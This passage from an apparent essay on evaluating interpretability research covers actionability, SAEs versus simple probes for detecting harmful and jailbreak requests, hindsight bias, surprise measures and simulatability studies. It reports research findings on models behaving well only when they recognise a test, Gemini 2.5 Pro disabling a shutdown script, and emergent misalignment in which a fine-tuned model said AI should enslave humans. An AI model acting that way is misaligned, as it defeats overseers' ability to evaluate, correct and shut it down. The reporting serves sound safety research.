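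## The case for judging findings by their use

The pronoun circuit that ACDC outlined was surprising, and Conmy and colleagues checked it carefully. But a company that runs a chatbot could read about the circuit and do nothing differently. Some researchers would therefore judge interpretability by what people do with it, rather than by whether it surprises anyone or agrees with known facts.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions with a purpose outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision, prompted by the insight, that "would not have been taken otherwise". Actionability varies along two dimensions: concreteness, which is how precisely the work specifies the action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

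Suppose an investigator finds that an essay grader rewards paragraph breaks. If she remarks that this could help make grading fairer, her work is neither very concrete nor well validated. If she tells the vendor to strip out paragraph breaks before grading, her proposal is concrete. She could validate it by making the change herself and showing that the marks then agree better with teachers' marks. Orgad and colleagues cite a real example from robotics, in which Agia and colleagues estimated which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

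Orgad and colleagues give researchers a six-step checklist: define the problem, identify who will use the result, propose an action, try it out where possible, test it in realistic settings, and measure success by practical effects. The last step includes comparing the result with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They don't want every paper to meet this standard, and they describe exploratory work with no immediate use as essential to the field.

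### Does a useful finding have to surprise someone?

If a finding counts only when it leads to a decision that nobody would otherwise have made, it has to change somebody's mind. Suppose the official who bought the grader will suspend it once she thinks it probably rewards length for its own sake. The padding experiment raised her confidence in this from 20% to 80%, so she suspends it. The teacher who was already 95% sure would have suspended it without the experiment.

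But the size of the surprise matters less than whether it changes a decision. If the official would act only above 90%, the experiment would surprise her just as much, but she would not suspend the grader. A colleague who starts at 48% and shares her original threshold would suspend it after seeing only weak evidence, since a likelihood ratio of 1.2 is enough to raise 48% to 53%.

A finding may also change what people believe about a tool rather than about the model. A company may already assume that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, yet install a detector only after someone shows that it is cheap and accurate.

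Read literally, the definition undervalues reassuring results. Suppose a company audits a model, finds nothing wrong and releases it as planned. The audit changed no decision, but it was still worth doing if the company would have delayed the release over a bad result. A better test, as with surprise, would be whether the work could have changed a decision.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

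Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why the team had changed course. Their priority is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, turns out well. They now pick a goal that would help with this and an objective test on today's models, called a proxy task, to track progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

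Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and SAEs did no better than this very simple method.

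Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is also evidence that a finding is true. It is some evidence, but an intervention can work for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues point out that if the vector contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but the rise to 8% doesn't rule it out. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss strategic deception.

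### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

The team's experience with SAEs helped prompt the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and for the first half of that year it mainly tried to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda recalls learning little from this. The scores improved, but nobody knew what they could do with better scores.

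Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried a practical task, and in March 2025 they reported on using SAEs to detect harmful requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks. One detector was an ordinary linear probe, which could use all the activations at one point in Gemma 2 9B. The others were SAE probes, which could use only between 1 and about 50 SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

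The opposite happened. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, while the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmful examples included no questions. Smith and colleagues removed flaws like this from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the 113 probing tests on Gemma 2 9B, found that simple methods could also detect such flaws. It also found that adding SAEs to a combination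 of simpler detectors did not consistently improve it.

Smith and colleagues set aside basic research on SAEs, at least for the time being. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with their reading of the experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because the experiment tested whether detectors work better on new data when they depend on few concepts. He also didn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a detector and never examine what it has learned. He thought that if SAEs lose to such a probe, people should become more doubtful about the need for interpretability in general, not just about SAEs. Nanda replied that the team had changed its mind because of many results, including failures on other tasks and known defects in SAEs, and that SAEs had succeeded mostly in discovery or in rather contrived settings.

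They also disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks guessed that only about 35% of its expected value comes from finding problems nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but have no examples that isolate it. For example, a model might report what it thinks is true or what it thinks the user believes. If the two coincide in all the available data, nobody can train an ordinary probe to tell them apart.

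Marks had tried something similar with a model that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his coauthors used SAE features to remove this reliance without any data labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive. Another participant in the exchange doubted that researchers would often lack the data they needed, since they could put the same effort into creating it.

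### Tools that compete in practice

Stephen Casper, who later published scored predictions about interpretability, argued in 2023 that the field should produce tools that compete with other methods in practice. Orgad and colleagues cite him for the claim that weak evaluation was holding such tools back, and Nanda and colleagues list him among the people who made their argument earlier.

Since then, researchers have compared interpretability methods with ordinary ones much more often, and the results have frequently supported Casper's complaint. In the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. But models have also begun to misbehave in ways that developers urgently need to explain, so a good interpretability tool would now have more uses.

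*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool that seems to meet his standard. The method trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. The tool's developers ran these tests themselves, but they checked the audit findings with independent methods.

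Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. It used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work, but now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may learn less from what models write, now that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

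An interpretability tool that loses to a simple baseline today could become necessary later, which complicates comparisons between the two. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They needed no white-box tools, but the same approach may fail on a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

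### Two hard cases

Few people would have predicted that the small network trained on modular addition would use a Fourier transform, but it is hard to think of a decision outside interpretability that depends on this finding. Orgad and colleagues would accept such work as exploratory, but Nanda and colleagues would be more demanding because they worry that findings from toy models won't carry over to advanced ones.

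Neither answer gives a way to choose between two exploratory projects that nobody can use yet. Orgad and colleagues ask whether a finding holds up in other models and settings, but this mainly tests whether the finding is sound. Nanda and colleagues suggest using the hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention, then checking the prediction. This is close to Popper's risky test, so people who judge research by its use still seem to need something like surprise to judge work that has no use yet.

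The harmful-request probe raises the opposite problem. Hardly anyone would be surprised that activations contain information about harmful intent, and the probe doesn't show whether the model uses it. Yet Smith and colleagues expect developers to find many uses for such probes as monitors that take little compute. They were also surprised by how well this one worked, and that kind of surprise could persuade a company to install it.

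A company choosing a monitor doesn't need to care whether Marks is right that such a probe isn't interpretability. A funder should care, because a successful detector is a poor reason to pay for research into explanations if its developers never needed an explanation to build it. Detecting what people mean by harmful intent is also different from understanding what the model represents. Another commenter on the SAE results compared this to a general with foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from his own. Understanding their idea would help him predict what they will do, even if it is a poor guide to whether they are behaving honourably in his sense.

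### Discoveries that find a use late

The most common objection to judging research by its use is that nobody can tell in advance what will be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research for this reason. Richard Ngo, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, adds that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it.

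Interpretability also has examples of exploratory work that proved useful. Orgad and colleagues say that the discovery of induction heads, first described in 2021, directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that Gu and Dao published in 2024. A 2021 study of how transformers store information likewise led to methods for editing the facts a model stores. These cases show that exploratory work can become useful within a few years, but not how often, because nobody has counted the discoveries that were never used.

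Nanda and colleagues concede that they may be giving up some breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research to do. They still think the field has too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They recommend exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would validate any findings, and extending the deadline no more than once. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the task can be a simple prediction. The researchers who discovered induction heads could have met this requirement by disabling the heads and checking whether the model got worse at continuing repeated text, long before anyone designed Mamba.

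It is harder to say whether the team was right to stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, and that ordinary improvements in network design make 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, reverse-engineering may be much easier than Nanda and colleagues thought.

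Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons in language models are useful. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Someone who had tested them only as detectors would probably have abandoned them.

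## How to measure surprise before the result is known

Anyone who wants to reward surprise needs a way to measure it. Asking reviewers after they have read a result works poorly, because hindsight bias makes it hard for them to judge what they would have predicted without it.

### Judging predictability afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of little-known events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Different groups read different endings, so most of these sentences were false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading an outcome raised its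 estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, students who knew the outcome had to answer as if they didn't, and the rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, they had to guess how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. A reviewer judging how surprising a result is to the field faces much the same task. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution after their defeats. A reviewer may similarly remember the earlier papers that pointed towards a result and forget those that pointed elsewhere.

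Some of the rise could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about what was likely. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two of each, putting each ball back, and then draws a fifth ball, which is blue. If every mix seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of blue should rise from 50% to 57%. But 57% is the right estimate for the next ball, and a reviewer judging how surprising the fifth ball was needs the 50% that applied before anyone drew it.

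Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied the same problem with scientific results. They had in mind observers who call a study's results so predictable that nobody needed to run it. Readers who were told an experiment's result thought it more likely to recur in later trials than did readers who considered it only as a possibility. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) describes a successful replication with 608 people. *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a random person who knows the result has about a 61% chance of giving a higher estimate than a random person who doesn't.

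FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. One, with 890 people, succeeded, and two failed. People can sometimes correct for knowing the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had learned an outcome gave it an average probability of 59%, but this fell to 49% when the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't know it. A careful reviewer might do the same, but an editor reading the review couldn't tell whether she had, so it is better to record expectations beforehand.

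### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The simpler of two common measures is surprisal, −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the audience gave to the outcome that occurred. Before the padding experiment, the official with the essay grader gave a rise in marks an overall probability of

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

When the marks rose, her surprisal was −log₂(0.20), or 2.3 bits. The teacher who was already 95% sure had given the rise a probability of 76%, so his surprisal was only 0.4 bits.

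Surprisal depends on how precisely someone describes the outcome. The official might give "marks rise" a probability of 20% and "marks rise by between 3.1 and 3.2 points" a probability of 1%, although both could describe the same result. Researchers therefore need to set the list of outcomes before they ask anyone for probabilities.

Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changed the audience's beliefs about the hypotheses. It is the divergence between beliefs before and after:

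D = Σ P(h given E) × log₂[P(h given E) / P(h)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses, h, and E is the evidence. The official's probability that the grader rewards length rose from 20% to 80%, so

D = 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits

For the teacher, D is only about 0.06 bits. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ greatly. The exact sequence of 20 coin tosses had a surprisal of 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise would normally be zero.

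Bayesian surprise is usually closer to what a funder wants to know, but it is harder to measure because someone has to choose the hypotheses and find out what people believe about each. It also measures how far beliefs moved, whether or not they moved towards the truth, so an artefact that misled everyone would score highly.

Researchers can calculate the expected Bayesian surprise of an experiment before they run it. If the marks had not risen, the official's probability would have fallen to 5%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.14 bits. She thought this outcome was 80% likely, so her expected Bayesian surprise was 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.14, or about 0.35 bits. The teacher's was about 0.09 bits. A funder could use this number to reward experiments for their potential to surprise people, whatever the result.

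### Hiding a real result among possible ones

Jan Betley and colleagues tested how surprising their result was before publishing it. The result was about behaviour, not interpretability. They reported it in February 2025, and it later appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for coding help, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it chose leading Nazis as dinner party guests. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

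Before announcing their emergent misalignment result, Owain Evans and his colleagues showed researchers who didn't know about the work a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones among them. The respondents rated how surprising each result would be, and they found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans, a senior member of the team, later called this "a little survey" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He gave no sample size or average rating there, and he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the result.

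The design is good because respondents who don't know which results are real can't be influenced by them, and their ratings of the invented results provide a comparison. If someone rates everything as surprising, a high rating for the real result means little. However, surprise ratings aren't probabilities, so nobody can convert them directly into bits. The comparison also depends on the invented results. If most of them are dull, a strange result will stand out, and respondents may guess that it is real.

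After the announcement, some people said on social media that the result was obvious. When Evans told one of them that researchers in the survey had not expected it, the critic answered that he disagreed with those researchers. Another person said that he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. But he seems to have predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which is true but would have fitted many other results equally well. One of Betley's referees at *Nature* called the result very surprising, while another said that earlier work on refusals made it unsurprising.

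Some critics objected to the description of the result instead. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) cited the survey in describing the effect as highly unexpected, and reported a stronger version of it in smaller models. A commenter replied that the GPT-4o model in the original study had given misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions the researchers had selected, but less than 6% on preregistered questions. A survey respondent might find a broadly malicious model astonishing and a 6% rate only mildly odd. The list therefore needs to state the size of each effect as well as its kind.

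People can also fit a theory to a result afterwards. According to one theory, models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text, and writing insecure code makes the malicious ones more prominent. In an online debate, a critic argued that the theory's supporters would have claimed the opposite result as evidence too. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so the theory could just as easily have predicted a careless model. A supporter replied that the test is whether malice becomes more common than it was before the training. This is a good answer, because if malicious people are more likely than others to write such code, seeing it should raise the probability of malice, however rare malice is. But the theory doesn't predict how much, and the critic was right that a prediction written down beforehand would have been more convincing.

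### Casper's ten predictions

On May 5, 2024, Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do, with a probability for each. The paper came out later that month. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the list. Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had assigned.

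| What the paper might contain | Probability | Happened? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging whether features look meaningful | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Edits to hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Using an SAE to remove abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
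| Fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Adversarial training that perturbs SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Edits to arbitrary behaviours, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** |

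The total is simply the number of predictions fulfilled minus the number expected:

Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) = Σxᵢ − Σpᵢ = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

where xᵢ is 1 if the paper did the thing and 0 if it didn't. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, although he praised its experiments.

He had nevertheless predicted it very well. Everything he thought more likely than not happened, and nothing else did. His surprisals for the ten outcomes add up to 2.0 bits, less than the 5.0 bits he should have expected on average from his own probabilities.

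The two conclusions are compatible because the score measures achievement, and surprisal measures how improbable the outcomes were. Casper gave seven ambitious results low probabilities that added up to 1, so he expected about one of them to happen, even though he thought each one probably wouldn't. A paper that produced the most likely outcome in every case would therefore score −0.74. If the ten outcomes were independent, the score's standard deviation would be about 1, so −0.74 is an ordinary result and weak evidence that anything went wrong at Anthropic.

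The score also depends on who judges the predictions. Casper judged them himself after seeing the paper. When a commenter asked whether its steering experiments were a practical success, he replied that the team had chosen favourable examples and had not compared steering with other methods. If he had counted the experiments as fulfilling his sixth prediction, the score would have been +0.26. The Manifold question allowed the field another year to achieve at least eight of the ten things, and it resolved to no.

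Casper's list is also limited as a measure of surprise because it could contain only what he had thought of. If the paper had included an important discovery that wasn't on the list, the score would not have changed.

### Collecting forecasts routinely

Social scientists have gone further in collecting predictions. Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019) that researchers should routinely gather forecasts of their results before anyone knows them. They expected forecasts to show readers how far a result differed from what people had believed, make null results easier to publish if forecasters had expected a large effect, and help researchers choose which experiments to run. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which opened in 2020, lets researchers post their planned studies and collect forecasts.

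In an earlier study, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would work at a simple typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

If the average forecast is more accurate than nearly all of the experts, it will tend to understate how surprised a typical expert was. Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose half of a field gives a result a 5% chance and the other half gives it 95%. If the result occurs, the average forecast of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the average of the individual surprisals is 2.2 bits. Researchers should therefore keep the individual forecasts, so that they can distinguish a result that settles a dispute from one that everybody was unsure about.

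Forecasts seem to suit planned experiments better than exploratory ones, since nobody can ask for the probability of a feature that nobody has imagined. But a team that finds something unexpected inside a model can still measure surprise if it asks people for forecasts before telling them the result. Betley and colleagues already had their results when they wrote the list for their emergent misalignment survey. The main drawbacks of asking first are that it takes up experts' time and the finding might leak.

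### Language models as stand-ins

Language models could estimate a field's expectations much more cheaply than experts could. Evans and colleagues, who want scientists to design research for surprise, suggest calibrating these estimates against surveys of the field's members and against their citations and data.

In *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a language model's surprise to guide automated research. Their system proposes hypotheses about a data set and tests them. It asks a language model repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing the model the test results, and treats the change in the answers as Bayesian surprise. It then searches further along the lines of inquiry that produced the most surprise. Across 21 data sets, it made 5% to 29% more discoveries that were surprising by this measure than competing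 methods did. Human experts found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising.

The first figure mostly shows that the system is good at finding what it searches for. The second is more relevant but hard to interpret alone. If experts were also surprised by two-thirds of the findings the model had expected, the model's surprise would not help predict theirs.

Language models can also be poor at predicting research results. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested them on more than 5,000 questions related to emergent misalignment. Each question asked whether training a given model on a given data set would noticeably increase a particular kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery. The score was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case where the behaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.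 Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly.

A more structured method scored 0.80. One language model examined the training data and rated how strongly and broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often that behaviour had increased in earlier experiments and how common it was in the model before training. So there was enough information for a fairly good forecast, but the language models didn't use it well on their own.

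However, a stand-in for experts should be judged by how closely its predictions match theirs, not by its accuracy. A model that predicts results badly might still match experts who also predict badly, and one that predicts better than they do would underestimate their surprise. In February 2025, a perfect forecaster would have expected emergent misalignment, but it surprised the surveyed researchers.

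Models can also show something like hindsight bias. If a model's training data includes text from after February 2025, it probably includes descriptions of emergent misalignment, and asking the model to ignore them may work no better than asking Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome. A fair test would use a model whose training data ends before the result became public.

Researchers could run such a test by giving the model and a large sample of the intended audience the same list, with real results hidden among invented ones, and comparing their probabilities. A reasonable standard would be for the model to come as close to the audience's average as a panel of, say, ten of its members would. Researchers should look most closely at unlikely results, where small errors in probability change the surprisal most. If experts gave a result a 5% chance and the model gave it 20%, the estimated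 surprisal would be 2.3 bits instead of 4.3. Researchers would also need to repeat the test for each audience, because a model that matched the expectations of people who build SAEs might be quite wrong about those of the engineers who decide whether to install a monitor.

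## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Besides forecasting research results, people can predict a model's output on inputs they haven't seen it handle. If they learn something new about the model from an explanation, their predictions should improve. Simulatability is how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can make these predictions.

Researchers use two kinds of test to measure whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. In forward simulation, people study examples of the model's behaviour, then predict its output on new inputs. A teacher might read essays along with a grading model's marks and explanations, then predict the marks it will give other essays. In counterfactual simulation, people see one input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the model's output when the input is altered. The teacher might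 predict an essay's new mark after its paragraph breaks are removed.

In both tests, the explanation's contribution is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a typical design. The predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and guesses how the model will answer the altered input. It then guesses again with the explanation added.

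### How an average can hide a revealing explanation

Suppose a teacher predicts whether the essay grader will pass or fail each of 100 essays, and gets 80 right. After reading the explanations, she predicts again and corrects 8 of her 20 wrong guesses, but changes 4 of her 80 right guesses to wrong ones.

| Essays | Number | Right without explanations | Right with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
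| Grader defied her expectation | 20 | 0 | 8 | +40 points |
| Grader did what she expected | 80 | 80 | 76 | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 80 | 84 | +4 points |

The explanations raised her accuracy from 0% to 40% on the 20 essays she had first got wrong, the only ones where it could improve. Her overall accuracy rose by only 4 points, which makes the explanations look almost useless. The better people already know a model, the fewer inputs they guess wrong, and the less an improvement on those inputs raises the average. Researchers should therefore split the inputs by whether the first guess was right.

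The 40 points probably overstate how much the explanations helped, though, because some of the teacher's wrong guesses were just bad luck. Suppose other teachers guess twice without seeing any explanations, and on average correct 5 of their 20 wrong guesses and change 5 of their 80 right ones to wrong ones. Their overall accuracy stays the same, but their accuracy on the essays they first got wrong rises by 25 points because of regression to the mean. The explanations then account for only 15 of the 40 points. They may not have done any harm either, since the teachers without explanations changed more right guesses to wrong ones than the teacher who had them.

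One remedy is a control group like this. Another is to use one group's guesses to identify which inputs are surprising, then test the explanations on different people.

### Early studies with people

The early studies are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested small classifiers and explanations that few people would use on a modern language model. But they are still some of the most careful experiments in which people tried to predict what a model would do.

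Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected about 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates about what two classifiers would output. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer. This also gave a lot of weight to cases where the classifier did something a sensible person wouldn't expect.

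Two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in some setting. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A method that showed students a similar known example raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by about 10 points. However, Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no method worked. The estimates were also imprecise, with a 95% interval for LIME's gain of roughly 2 to 20 points. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains.

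Students also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. On the income data, LIME scored 5.4 and a combination of four methods scored 5.1, but the combination raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly, although their data couldn't rule out a modest association. Users' ratings are therefore a poor way to find out which explanations help them predict what a model will do.

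An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one case, the classifier had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and a method called Anchor produced the rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make a positive rating very likely. The altered review said "teary" instead. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict the new rating.

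In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more opportunity to learn. Their 173 participants guessed whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review and watched the model's confidence change. Each participant tried about 225 versions. Those who studied a simple linear model guessed correctly only 53% of the time without explanations and 54.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is striking because the explanations were the model's actual word weights, and many people consider linear models easy to interpret. Explanations didn't clearly improve predictions for BERT, an early Google language model, either.

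But simulation accuracy missed something that some participants had learned. Arora and colleagues also asked them to edit reviews to make the model less confident, with no explanations visible. People who had seen the linear model's weights did slightly better at this, though the evidence was borderline. The effect was clearest when the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed people the 20 words it most associated with each label, along with highlights in the text. These participants then changed BERT's label on 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people without explanations. Someone can know that a word pushes a model towards "fake" and still guess the model's label wrong, because they can't add up the effects of every word in a review.

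In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to language models' own explanations. They measured how accurately a predictor did with the explanations, but didn't subtract its accuracy without them. By that measure the teacher would have scored 84%, although she got 80% with no help. Some of their questions also required knowledge that the explanation didn't provide. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. To predict its answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, someone would also need to know what weight it would give for the bill.

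### When language models explain themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to a similar case from real data. The two cases usually differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

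Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain was between 11% and 37%. The paper describes the best explanations as fixing about a third of wrong predictions, but the measure subtracts any right predictions that the explanations turn wrong. The teacher corrected 40% of her wrong guesses, yet her normalised gain would be 0.04/0.20, or 20%. So the best explanations may have fixed more than a third of wrong predictions while turning some right ones wrong.

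The explanations sometimes misled the predictors. For about 5% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations beat these substitutes by only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The substitutes provided about 90% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the internals of the model they were explaining. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a sensible reason for the answer, and only a small part from any information a model has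 about itself.

Explanations helped much less in a smaller study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. For example, a follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might ask about a sports car. Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

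The average gain was small, and it doesn't seem to have been much larger for surprising answers, at least in the hardest category. These questions changed an assumption, such as by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. People correctly predicted only 36% of GPT-4's answers without explanations, worse than tossing a coin, and 40% with them. These figures aren't broken down by each person's first guess, so explanations could still have corrected many predictions and caused many new errors. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

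Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, and found average gains of about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. The judges had to decide whether an answer could be inferred, so some of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge and people agreed only about 60% of the time, while random yes-or-no guesses would agree about half the time. Mayne and colleagues used only model predictors, so their result may be weak evidence of how much people would learn.

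### Explaining behaviour that was unexpected

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing explanations where they should matter most. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out behaviour that seemed unexpected. The investigator then edited each prompt in several ways to find what caused the behaviour.

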